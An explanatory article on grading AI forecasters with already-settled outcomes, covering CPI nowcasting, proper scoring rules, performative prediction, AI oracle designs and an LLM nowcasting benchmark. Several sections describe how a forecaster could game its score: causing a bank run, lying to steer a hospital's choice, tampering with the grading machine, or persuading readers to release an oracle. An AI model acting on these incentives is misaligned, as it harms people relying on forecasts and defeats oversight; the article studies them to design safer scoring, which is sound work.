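# Training and grading AI forecasters on outcomes already determined but not yet revealed

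## What does it mean to forecast an outcome that is already settled?

An AI forecaster is a computer system that assigns probabilities to events or estimates quantities. Most recent ones run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text. People grade these systems by comparing their predictions with what happened, so they have to wait when the outcome lies in the future. A settled outcome is already fixed in the world, whether or not the forecaster or the public knows it. Examples are last month's inflation before the statistics office announces it and an election that took place after the model's training data end. The forecaster can be as uncertain about these outcomes as about next year's weather, but the grader can get the answer within days or immediately.

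### One figure and its dates

The US consumer price index (CPI) for March 2026 is an example. The CPI measures the average change in the prices that urban households pay for goods and services. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index News Release* (2026), published at 8:30 a.m. Eastern time on 10 April, reported that prices rose 0.9% in March, after rising 0.3% in February. Gasoline rose 21.2% and accounted for nearly three quarters of the March increase.

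The outcome was settled before that morning. Data collectors gather prices throughout the month, in three periods of about ten days each, and the index represents the whole month, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index Frequently Asked Questions*. By the end of 31 March, every price that could enter the figure was already set. Specialists still had to check the data and adjust them when, for instance, a package had shrunk, but nothing that shoppers or oil markets did in April could change March prices.

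Settlement differs from resolution, which is when a question's answer is officially established under a particular rule. "How much did prices rise in March?" has at least three official answers: 0.9% after seasonal adjustment, 1.0% before it, and 3.3% over twelve months. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also revises seasonally adjusted figures for up to five years, while it treats the unadjusted index as final on release. A well-specified question therefore names the series and the date on which the figure will be read. Occasionally a settled outcome never resolves. The release gives no monthly change for October or November 2025 because government funding had lapsed. Shoppers still paid prices that October, but a question about the official monthly change would have had no answer.

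The knowledge cutoff is the date the developer gives for the end of the model's training data. The forecast date is the day the forecaster gives its answer. Usually the forecaster may use everything available up to that day, but a tester can forbid evidence from after an earlier date, called the information cutoff.

### Four designs

A forecast of the March figure made on 20 February is a live forecast because the outcome is not yet settled, and the grader has to wait seven weeks to score it. Monthly inflation had been running at 0.2% or 0.3%, so a good forecaster would probably have given 0.9% a very low probability. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) built a large live test of this kind, *ForecastBench*. Every two weeks they release 1,000 questions with no known answer, drawn from a bank of 6,435 they had collected from prediction markets, forecasting platforms and public datasets.

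On 5 April the same question calls for a nowcast, an estimate of a quantity for the current or just-ended period before its official publication. In *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting*, Wilsens, Antonio and Claeskens (2025) distinguish this from forecasting because the events have already happened, or are happening now, and are hidden only by a delay in observing or reporting them. Epidemiologists nowcast infections that no doctor has yet diagnosed, and insurers nowcast accidents that customers have not yet reported. Nowcasters of the March CPI had plenty of evidence, since drivers had seen gasoline prices at the pump all month. RTTNews reported that economists had expected 0.9%, the same figure the Bureau published. This is a problem for the tester, because a forecaster can score very well on such a question by copying the consensus.

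Suppose next that on 8 April somebody inside the Bureau who has seen the finished number asks a model to forecast it. This is a hidden-answer test. The prices were already settled on 5 April, but now the examiner knows the answer and can score the forecast at once. For the CPI, the example has to be hypothetical. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* handbook entry explains that the Bureau encrypts its pre-release data and locks up paper copies, and that the law bars staff who have seen the figures from certain financial transactions. Hidden-answer tests suit questions where the people who know the answer are free to use it for testing.

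Finally, a tester in April 2027 could take a model whose training data stop in February 2026, give it no later documents, and ask about March 2026. This is a backtest, a test on past, publicly known events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes it as giving the system the knowledge of some past time and asking about events between then and the present. If no later information reaches the model, it is in the same position as the live forecaster of February 2026, and the grader already has the answer. But Paleka and colleagues call stated knowledge cutoffs "more of a guideline than a guarantee", and if the training data run past 10 April 2026, the exercise measures recall. Temporal leakage is any route by which information from after the information cutoff reaches the forecaster.

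| Design | Forecast date in the example | Wait for the score | Questions available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live forecast | 20 February 2026, before settlement | Seven weeks here; years for some questions | Thousands open at any time | The wait |
| Nowcast | 5 April 2026, between settlement and publication | Five days | Few: only quantities with a reporting delay | Narrow subject matter, with other people's estimates close at hand |
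| Hidden-answer test | 8 April 2026, while the examiner holds the figure | None | As many as the holders of unpublished answers will write | Relies on secrecy and on the examiner's choice of questions |
| Backtest | April 2027, with an information cutoff in February 2026 | None on the day of the test | Very many: whatever people have recorded since the cutoff | Temporal leakage |

The zero in the last row makes the backtest look slightly better than it is. Its questions must come from the period after the model's knowledge cutoff, so if the cutoff is very recent, the tester has to wait for enough events to happen.

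Live forecasts, unlike the others, can also sometimes influence the outcomes they predict.

### Scoring what has already happened

It may seem odd to give a 70% chance that prices rose by at least 0.9% in a month that is over, since they either did or did not. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter illustrates this puzzle with a coin. When he asks for the probability of heads before the flip, people happily say 50–50. He then flips the coin, looks at it, covers it and asks again. Most people hesitate, then grudgingly repeat 50–50. The same number that described the chance of heads before the flip now describes only their ignorance of the result.

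Scoring rules also treat settled and unsettled outcomes the same way, because they depend only on the stated probability and the outcome, not on when the outcome was determined. The most common rule for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 stands for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the answer is yes and 0.49 if it is no, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way. The logarithmic score, which goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1952, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the correct answer. With the sign reversed, it is a loss, and lower is again better.

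Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster expects the best score by stating its true probability. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, reserve "strictly proper" for rules under which the honest report is the only best one, and the Brier and logarithmic scores both qualify. To see this at work, take a question whose true probability is 0.7. A forecaster who reports 0.7 can expect a Brier score of

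0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

One who reports 0.9 can expect

0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25,

which is no better than always saying 50%. In general, if the true probability is p and the report is q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The p(1 − p) term is the uncertainty of the question itself, which nobody can remove without better evidence. The (q − p)² term is the price of misreporting, and only an honest report brings it to zero.

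| Report, when the true probability is 0.7 | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite |

The same report is best under both rules, but they penalize bad reports by different amounts. The Brier score penalizes overstating by 0.2 and understating by 0.2 equally. The logarithmic score penalizes overstating more in this case, and a forecaster who claims certainty and is wrong even once receives an infinite penalty that no later forecasts can offset.

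Some plausible scoring rules are not proper. Suppose the reward is the probability the forecaster put on the right answer. If the true probability is 0.7, the expected reward for reporting q is 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming certainty. A rule that counts only whether the forecaster favoured the right side is proper, but not strictly so, because 0.51 and 0.99 get the same score. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau had this sort of gaming in mind when he introduced his score. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that forecasters end up "playing the system" instead of studying the weather. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), proper rules grew into a general method during the 1970s, with uses in economics and psychology as well as meteorology.

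The CPI is a quantity, so a forecaster may prefer to spread probability over many possible values. The continuous ranked probability score grades such a forecast by adding up the Brier scores for every possible threshold (did prices rise by more than 0.1%, by more than 0.2%, and so on). If the forecaster gives a single number, the score is the distance between that number and the true value.

What can a "true probability" of 0.7 mean for a month that is over? On Spiegelhalter's preferred reading, it means that the event should occur on 70% of all the occasions when the forecaster says 70%. This works as well for settled outcomes as for open ones. It is also, in effect, the definition of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on 1,000 days is perfectly calibrated if it rains on 700 of them.

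Psychologists were scoring people's probability judgments about settled facts decades before anyone tried it on language models. In *Probability Judgment Accuracy*, Yates, Zhu and colleagues (1989) asked 62 people in China and 44 in the United States 29 general-knowledge questions, such as whether potatoes grow best in cool or warm climates. Each person chose an answer and gave the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. The average Brier scores were 0.226 and 0.220, not much better than the 0.25 a person gets by assigning 50% to every answer. The main fault was overconfidence. The Chinese group gave 100% to nearly half of its answers, but only about 83% of those were correct.

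Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful, though. Brier's paper gives an example of ten rain forecasts, where it rained three times out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would have given wet and dry days the same forecast, scoring 0.21. The actual forecasts scored better, at about 0.10, because they were high on the wet days and low on most of the dry ones. Both scores are halved to match the modern version, since Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately. Gneiting and Raftery call the concentration of the forecasts sharpness, and describe the aim as the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

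### The cost of waiting

The cleanest way to test a forecaster is to ask about the future and wait, because answers that do not exist yet cannot leak. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard, but explain that researchers rarely rely on it because it can take months or years and developers want to compare new models quickly. Karger and colleagues set horizons of 7 days to 10 years for their dataset questions. Their first round tested 17 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers have already replaced both models, but the ten-year questions from that round will not come due until the mid-2030s.

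Grading a forecaster takes longer than the horizon of a single question, because one outcome gives very little evidence of accuracy. If two forecasters say 0.7 and 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7, the overconfident one gets the better Brier score on every question that resolves yes, which is seven times out of ten. The overconfidence shows only in much worse scores on the other three. If every question has a true probability p, and one forecaster always gives p while the other is always off by d, the average gap between their scores reaches twice its standard error after roughly 16p(1 − p)/d² independent questions. With p at 0.7, that is 84 questions for an error of 0.2 and about 1,340 for an error of 0.05. A tester who relied on the monthly CPI alone would need seven years to detect the larger error and more than a century to detect the smaller one.

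Asking many questions at once helps, but related questions add less information than independent ones would. Separate questions on gasoline, energy and overall inflation in March would have depended largely on the same jump in fuel prices, so three answers would have given little more information than one.

Karger and colleagues shorten the wait for questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms by scoring each open question provisionally against the previous day's crowd forecast. Until the question resolves, this score measures only how close a model is to the crowd. Developers who want to score forecasts quickly against actual outcomes have to use questions that are already settled, and they constantly need new ones. Karger and colleagues point to an earlier test set whose questions had all resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. By the time they wrote, the newest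 models had knowledge cutoffs after January 2024, so the set could no longer test them.

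## Can a forecast change the outcome it is graded on?

A live forecast can affect its own outcome if people act on it before the outcome is settled. A self-fulfilling forecast helps bring about what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A self-defeating forecast helps prevent what it predicts. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, 2020) describes a forecast that a disease will spread, which leads to drastic public health measures. These measures slow the spread, so the forecast looks wrong in hindsight.

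Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. Machine learning normally assumes that the data stay the same whichever model the developer picks. When predictions are performative, the data depend on the model, so "the best model" can mean two things. A performatively stable model has the lowest error on the data that its own use produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when every model is judged on the data that its own use would produce, so part of its advantage can come from making outcomes easier to predict.

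One of their examples, with numbers filled in, shows the difference. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time if nobody forecasts it, and each 10 points a forecast goes above 50% adds 2 points to that chance. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the 25 extra points add 5 and the chance becomes 75%. But forecasting about 83% gives the lowest expected Brier score. The chance of heads is then about 77%, so the forecast is off by almost 7 points, but the outcome is slightly more predictable, which lowers the expected score from 0.188 to 0.183.

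### A bank run with two correct forecasts

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, apply the idea to probabilities. In their example a newspaper's AI publishes the chance that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the number to decide whether to withdraw their money. They write f(p) for the chance of a run after the newspaper has published p. A forecast is a fixed point, or self-consistent, if f(p) = p, so that it is still correct once people have read it. Their curve has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Moving them to 5%, 50% and 95% makes the problem starker:

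f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.05)(p − 0.5)(p − 0.95).

| Published chance of failure | Actual chance after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6% | 0.036 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 20% | 14.9% | 0.130 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 85.1% | 0.130 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 |
| 100% | 96.4% | 0.036 |

Forecasts of 5% and 95% are both honest, and each has an expected Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, even though the bank almost certainly survives in one case and almost certainly fails in the other. If the calm fixed point were at 10%, it would have a worse expected score of 0.09, and the forecaster would do better by forecasting 95% and causing the run. Treutlein and Hudson prove in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* that, under every strictly proper rule that treats yes and no symmetrically, of two self-consistent forecasts, the one further from 50%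 has the better expected score.

Checking the forecaster's record would not reveal the problem. If it forecast a 95% chance of failure for a hundred such banks, about 95 would fail, and its forecasts would look well calibrated. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows how to build predictors that shape the data and still make predictions that no efficient test can tell apart from the true outcomes.

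The table also shows that neither honest forecast gets the best score. Reporting 0% makes depositors calmer still, and the lower risk of failure improves the expected score more than the small inaccuracy worsens it. The logarithmic score would deter a report of exactly 0%, but a report somewhat below 5% would still have a better expected score than 5%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, an honest report other than 0% or 100% almost never maximizes the score. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 points were common. For yes-or-no questions, if the forecast's influence is bounded, a designer can choose a scoring rule that brings the best report as close as desired to a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

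### Why a settled outcome breaks the loop

Suppose a regulator decided on Friday night whether to close the bank and will announce the decision on Monday. On Sunday a forecaster publishes its probability that the regulator chose to close it. Depositors may panic when they read the forecast, but they cannot change what the regulator decided. In the notation above, f(p) equals some constant q whatever the forecaster reports. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty in this ordinary case, so the best report is p = q. That is also the only fixed point, so the forecaster no longer has to choose between two self-consistent answers.

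This argument depends on when the outcome became fixed, not on the forecast's secrecy or the forecaster's intentions. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) states the general requirement that whoever produces the correct answer for training must do so without any causal influence from the forecaster's output. If the outcome was fixed before the forecast was made, most of this requirement is already met.

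The forecast can still do harm, since publishing a 95% forecast on Sunday could start a run at a different bank on Monday. Causing that run would not improve the forecaster's score on the Friday question, but a forecaster trying to maximize its total score over many questions might gain from it on later ones. The argument therefore also assumes that the forecaster treats each question separately.

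### Hiding the answer, or limiting it

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it and let it collect the maximum reward. The paper proposes two designs that should be safe even under these worst-case assumptions.

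The first is the counterfactual oracle. Let F be the quantity in question, o the oracle's answer and S a proper scoring rule. After the oracle answers, a random draw decides whether an "erasure" occurs, which happens with small probability. If it does, no human ever sees the answer. An automated system stores it, waits for F and pays the reward. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

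R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 otherwise. Since the oracle can earn something only when nobody reads its answer, it does best by reporting the expected value of F given an erasure, and an answer that manipulates readers earns it nothing.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, company number i earned 26 − i. If people did see it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from rounds in which nobody saw its prediction, and its error fell to zero in those rounds but not in rounds where people saw it. For example, the network learned to predict 6 for a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw the prediction, but the company earned 7.8 when people saw it. A prediction of 10.5 would have been correct when people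 saw it.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions because people who ask a question intend to read the answer, so an answer that assumes otherwise describes the wrong world. This matters a lot for bank runs and very little for the weather. The design is also slow, because the grader still has to wait for each outcome and can score only the forecasts that were erased. If 1% are erased, a test that needs 84 scored questions requires about 8,400 questions in total. With settled questions, the grader can score every forecast and people can read them all.

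Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list L of answers that its designers consider safe. For example, L might contain the companies on a stock exchange, and the question might be which share will do best next week. If the chosen share ranks r-th, the reward is (|L| − r)/(|L| − 1), which is 1 for the best share and 0 for the worst.

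A short list of allowed answers makes it hard for an oracle to send a dangerous message, but it does not prevent self-fulfilling answers. An oracle that may say only "5%" or "95%" about the bank can still cause the run. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore restrict the questions as well. The best questions are those whose outcome does not depend on the answer, which includes every settled question, or at least those where the best answer stays the same after people hear it. They also warn against splitting a long answer among several oracles. If five bits are safe and the question needs ten, two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message, unless the grader can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

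### Influence that survives settlement

Even after an event is settled, forecasts of it are graded against a record that somebody has to produce, and people with money at stake may try to change that record. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit an open area outside Jerusalem. Users of Polymarket, a prediction market, had bet on whether Iran would strike Israel on particular dates. According to Fox News' *Journalist reveals he received death threats from gamblers*, the bet was worth $14 million, and gamblers asked Fabian to describe the missile as "an interceptor fragment", presumably because that would not have counted as a strike. Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, described threats to kill him if he did not rewrite the story. One sender told him he had "90 minutes left to update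 the lie", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026).

The people who threatened Fabian were bettors with money at stake. A forecaster that only outputs probabilities cannot send threats, but its published number may still influence a resolver who must make a judgment call. If the resolver is a language model that searches the web, it could find articles quoting the forecast and treat them as evidence.

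A forecast can also change an outcome through later revisions. A company's profit for a quarter that has ended still depends partly on accounting decisions its managers make afterwards, and managers who have seen a prominent forecast may try to match it. Something similar could happen with any statistic that involves judgment, but it is much less likely for a figure like the CPI, which involves less judgment.

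A forecast could also affect whether anyone publishes the result. Suppose ten clinical trials have finished and six succeeded. A forecaster that gives each a 60% chance of success scores 0.24 on average, and one that gives each 90% scores 0.33. If the 90% forecasts raise expectations so much that the sponsors withhold three of the four failures, that forecaster scores 0.12 on the seven published trials. The overconfident forecaster has improved its score by changing which results count, without changing the result of any trial. Sponsors can prevent this by committing, before they see any forecasts, to publish their results.

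A capable enough system might also tamper with the machine that computes its score. Alex Turner raised this possibility in a comment replying to Dai, who had argued that a program that only measures the distance between a stored answer and an independent label leaves nothing to exploit. Dai later said that he had changed his mind. The risk is remote for a model that only returns a number, but more serious for an agent that can run code on the computers that grade it.

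The counterfactual design has another weakness when there are several oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after an erasure nobody should ask a second oracle the same question, because the first could anticipate this and predict a world shaped by the second one's answer. In an essay on oracles that ignore their own influence, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own answer but knows that people will read the other's. In the bank example, if one oracle says 20%, the other would answer 15%, the first would then say 11%, and so on towards 5%. Starting above 50%, they would move towards 95%. Two oracles can therefore reach a self-consistent forecast together even though each was designed to avoid it. If the question is already settled, the outcome doesn't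 change however many oracles answer, as long as none of them influences the resolver.

### What settled questions cannot teach

Training a model to forecast honestly on settled questions does not ensure that it will do so on open ones, where its forecast may affect the outcome. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. A model that predicts the world without its own forecast would give 20%. A model that chooses a forecast that stays true after publication could give 5% or 95%. A model that maximizes its expected score would give 0% or 100%. On settled questions, all three would give the same answer because the forecast has no effect, so the training data cannot favour any of them.

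Hudson and Treutlein see some reason to expect honest reporting, because any forecaster has to estimate the probabilities, and working out how to exploit its influence is an extra step that doesn't help in training. But an honest reporter still needs a way to choose between 5% and 95%. Their companion essay, *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, studies a forecaster that adjusts its answer to match its beliefs but does not try to change the outcome, and suggests that training on historical data could produce one. They show that this forecaster can settle only at fixed points. Which one it reaches depends on where it starts and on the details of the search. They conclude that the safest oracles would predict only things they cannot influence.

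The training method matters only when questions are still open. If the developer adjusts the model after each outcome while treating the outcome as given, the updates lead towards self-consistent forecasts. If the method tries different answers and reinforces those that score best, as some forms of reinforcement learning do, it can favour answers that make the outcome more predictable. Selection can also reintroduce an incentive to influence outcomes, because a developer who trains several models on resolved questions and keeps the one with the best live record may be choosing a model that changes outcomes. These arguments concern incentives and do not establish how deployed forecasters behave.

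### Making forecasters compete

Two further proposals address questions where the forecast influences the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) starts with the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. No forecast for these patients can be correct, because 20% die if the forecast is above 70% and they get the care, and 90% die if it is 70% or lower and they don't. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, the highest that still withholds the care.

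The hospital can instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and score only the one for the option it chooses. That removes the paradox but gives the forecaster a reason to lie. An honest forecaster puts the risk of death at 20% with extra care and 90% without, so the hospital gives the care and the expected Brier score is 0.16. A forecaster that falsely puts the risk with care at 95% persuades the hospital to withhold it and gets a better expected score of 0.09, because an outcome with a 90% chance is easier to predict than one with a 20% chance.

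Hudson proposes asking at least two forecasters and grading each on its score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the hospital towards an easy-to-predict option, because the others find that option just as easy to predict. The hospital also has to follow a suitable rule, such as acting on the most favourable forecast for each option. If one forecaster claims 95% with care and the other honestly says 20%, the hospital gives the care. The honest forecaster expects a score of 0.16 and the liar 0.72 (lower is better), so the honest forecaster wins by 0.56. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (a situation where no forecaster can gain by changing its report alone) the hospital picks the option it would pick if it knew the truth. Only zero-sum scoring rules like this one can achieve this.

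The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities and reach an equilibrium. Hudson also tested the method on small neural networks in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks with ordinary scoring learned to influence which action the simulated decision-maker chose. They became more accurate about the actions taken but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With joint scoring, both accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving. The test used the same kind of simple world as the theory, though one version gave the competing forecasters slightly different information.

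The method also needs a list of actions that captures how people will respond. In Hudson's example, a diner asks which restaurant to choose without specifying the meal. A forecast that they will not enjoy one restaurant could lead them to order something cheap there. A bank run is harder to handle. A regulator could ask for forecasts with and without a deposit guarantee, but thousands of depositors would read them and react in ways that neither option describes.

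### Reporting a range instead of a number

Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence the world, since people consult an oracle in order to act on what it tells them, and tries to take away the oracle's choice among self-consistent answers. In the 2026 proposal the oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of one. Let f(C) be the chance of the event after the oracle reports the set C, with f(∅) the chance if it gives no answer. A reader may narrow the set down and act on any part of it, so Heitzig requires the set to contain exactly the probabilities that could result:

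C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

Several sets may satisfy this equation. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that one of them, the least fixed point, lies inside all the others. The oracle must report this set, so it cannot choose among the solutions. If the forecast has no influence on the outcome, the set contains only the ordinary probability.

If the oracle reports only intervals, the right interval is simple to find under two conditions. A higher published probability must never lower the actual chance, and a published range must never provoke a reaction outside the range of reactions to the single numbers in it. The interval then runs from the chance without any forecast to the fixed point reached by publishing that chance, then publishing the chance that results, and so on. In the bank example, the chance of failure is 20% when nobody publishes a forecast, and repeated publishing lowers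 it to 15%, 11%, 8% and eventually 5%, so the oracle reports "5% to 20%". A counterfactual oracle would report 20%, while 5% is the forecast that stays true once people read it.

The interval depends heavily on what the chance would be without a forecast. If that chance were 49%, the interval would be 5% to 49%, and at 51% it would be 51% to 95%. A small error in estimating it could therefore turn a reassuring report into one that starts a run. Heitzig also describes a wider set that includes every self-consistent number. In a worked example about a start-up, where a forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would each be correct once announced, the wider set is everything from 10% to 90%. That range favors none of the three forecasts, but it is not much use to the founder. Somebody still has to choose between the narrow and wide versions in advance.

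The hardest requirement is that the oracle must estimate f for every report it might make, but we can observe only what follows the report it does make. Settled questions can't supply the missing outcomes, because their outcomes are the same whatever the oracle reports.

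## How well do AI systems estimate figures that exist but are not yet published?

Official statistics regularly provide outcomes that are determined but not yet revealed, because agencies publish most figures weeks after the period they describe. In a test on sixteen US indicators, the best AI agent matched professional economists overall, while most agents did worse than the economists on inflation. That result is based on fewer than 80 releases, and the agents could read other people's estimates.

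### How economists fill the gap

The wait for publication differs by series. In the United States, the Institute for Supply Management (ISM) publishes its survey of manufacturers on the first business day of the following month. Payroll employment comes out on the first Friday and the CPI around the middle of the month. The first estimate of gross domestic product (GDP) comes about a month after the quarter ends. On any given day, some series therefore run through last month while others stop earlier. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) call this pattern a ragged edge in *MACROCAST*. Nowcasters use the series that have arrived to estimate the ones that haven't.

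The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta uses a model called GDPNow to estimate GDP growth before the official figure is published. The model forecasts 13 components of GDP, according to *The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model during the pandemic* (2021), slides from a webinar held by the economists' association TABE. A factor model, which reduces many series to a few common movements, first forecasts the monthly data that are not out yet. Bridge equations then turn the monthly figures into estimates of the components. The Atlanta Fed doesn't adjust the result by judgment or change the code until the first official estimate is out. The nowcasts start about 90 days before that estimate, when the quarter is only a month old, so the earliest ones are largely forecasts of activity that hasn't happened.

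Insurers face a version of the same problem, because customers report accidents late. Suppose an insurer knows from past years that 60% of reports arrive in the month of the accident, 30% in the next month and 10% in the month after. By the end of July it has 45 reports of June accidents and 30 of July accidents. Since 90% of the June reports and 60% of the July reports should have arrived, the insurer divides 45 by 0.9 and 30 by 0.6 and estimates 50 accidents in each month. Actuaries use this idea in the chain ladder method to decide how much money to set aside. The estimates will be wrong if customers start reporting faster or slower, because a change in delay then looks like a change in the number of accidents.

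Wilsens and colleagues use machine learning to estimate the number of events and the reporting delay together. Their method uses its current estimates to fill in the missing reports, re-estimates both quantities from the completed table, and repeats. On Argentinian Covid-19 cases, a version built on decision trees was the most accurate. These counts have no single release day, so the tester has to decide when a count is complete.

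### An hourly test of four agents

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LiveMacroEval, a nowcasting test with sixteen indicators covering production, spending, prices, jobs and housing. It evaluated four AI agents with web search, built on the 2025 models GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-80B, on data released from 1 December 2025 to 5 May 2026.

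The agents made a new estimate of each indicator every hour, from the final week of the month it covered until its official release. For the March CPI, the estimates ran from the end of March until 10 April. The prompt defined each figure and its unit, gave its typical size, and told the agents to search for official releases, news, market moves, "trackers" and "expert consensus".

Zhao and colleagues compared the agents with three kinds of forecast:

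- **The Bloomberg consensus** is the median forecast of a panel of professional economists, collected in the final week before each release.
- **Five Federal Reserve nowcasts** come from the Atlanta, New York and St. Louis banks for GDP, the Cleveland bank for the CPI and the Chicago bank for unemployment. All but Chicago's rely essentially on public data.
- **A statistical baseline**, auto-ARIMA, extrapolates each indicator from its own past. Zhao and colleagues fitted it once at the start of each window and did not update it.

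### Two ways to score a nowcast

Simply adding up the errors would not work, because the indicators have different units. Existing home sales, measured in thousands, would account for 45% of the total squared error. The LiveMacro score instead weights each indicator by how strongly the stock market has reacted to it. For a released value X, a consensus C and a typical past surprise σ, the surprise is

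S = (X − C) / σ.

From 2,163 release times between 2010 and 2025, Zhao and colleagues estimated a number β for each indicator, which is the usual return on S&P 500 futures when S is 1. They measured returns from five minutes before a release to thirty minutes after it. For the CPI, β is about −0.11%, so unexpectedly high inflation lowers share prices. Putting the agent's last estimate in place of X gives the surprise it implies, and multiplying that by β gives a predicted return r̂. The consensus implies no surprise, so its predicted return is always zero. If r is the actual return, the score is

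LiveMacro = (E_cons − E_agent) / (E_cons + E_agent),

where E_agent is the sum of (r − r̂)² over all releases and E_cons is the sum of r².

Suppose the consensus for inflation is 3.0%, σ is 0.1, the Bureau reports 3.1%, and share prices fall by 0.11% as expected. An agent that forecast 3.1% scores 1. An agent that forecast 3.2% had the right direction but predicted a fall of 0.22%. Its error is as large as that of the consensus, so it scores 0, as does an agent that copied the consensus.

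Share prices also move for other reasons, so even perfect nowcasts would score well below 1. The reported results of a follow-up experiment in July and August 2026 imply that the surprises could account for only about 22% of the squared market movements. If the rest was unrelated noise, a perfect nowcaster would have scored about 0.12.

The LiveBetting score measures whether an agent could have made money on Polymarket, where traders buy contracts on ranges of values such as "2.0–2.5%". Every hour, a simulated bettor puts $1 on the range that contains the agent's current estimate, at the market price p. A winning bet pays 1/p dollars, so at a price of 11 cents it pays about $9. The average return over N bets is

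R = (1/N) × Σ (w / p) − 1,

where w is 1 if the range wins and 0 if it does not.

### What the agents got right and wrong

| Forecaster | LiveMacro score, all indicators | LiveBetting return, CPI only |
|---|---|---|
| Cleveland Fed nowcast | – | +92% |
| GPT-5 | +0.004 | −40% |
| Bloomberg consensus | 0 by definition | +44% |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 | −72% |
| Auto-ARIMA | −0.118 | – |
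| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 | +11% |

GPT-5 is effectively tied with the consensus, since its lead is well within the margin of error. Its results also depend heavily on the choice of score. On the CPI, its final estimates beat both the consensus and the other agents' estimates, but it lost 40 cents per dollar in the betting test, which counts every hourly estimate.

The agents did better at betting on GDP. All four made money and three beat the Atlanta Fed, although the New York Fed beat all four. On unemployment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first, ahead of the Chicago Fed, while the two Qwen models and the Bloomberg consensus lost every bet.

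The next table splits the LiveMacro score by indicator, in thousandths of a point. Positive numbers are improvements on the consensus. Zhao and colleagues picked the best agent for each indicator after seeing the results, so no single agent achieved all the scores in the last column.

| Indicator | Weight | Average agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPI | 33.0% | −22.8 | +8.8 (GPT-5) |
| ISM manufacturing index | 28.2% | +1.2 | +9.3 (GPT-5) |
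| Retail sales | 9.7% | −7.7 | −2.0 (GPT-5) |
| Real GDP | 8.1% | −1.7 | +1.6 (Qwen3-235B) |
| Payroll employment | 6.4% | −1.3 | +0.3 (Claude) |
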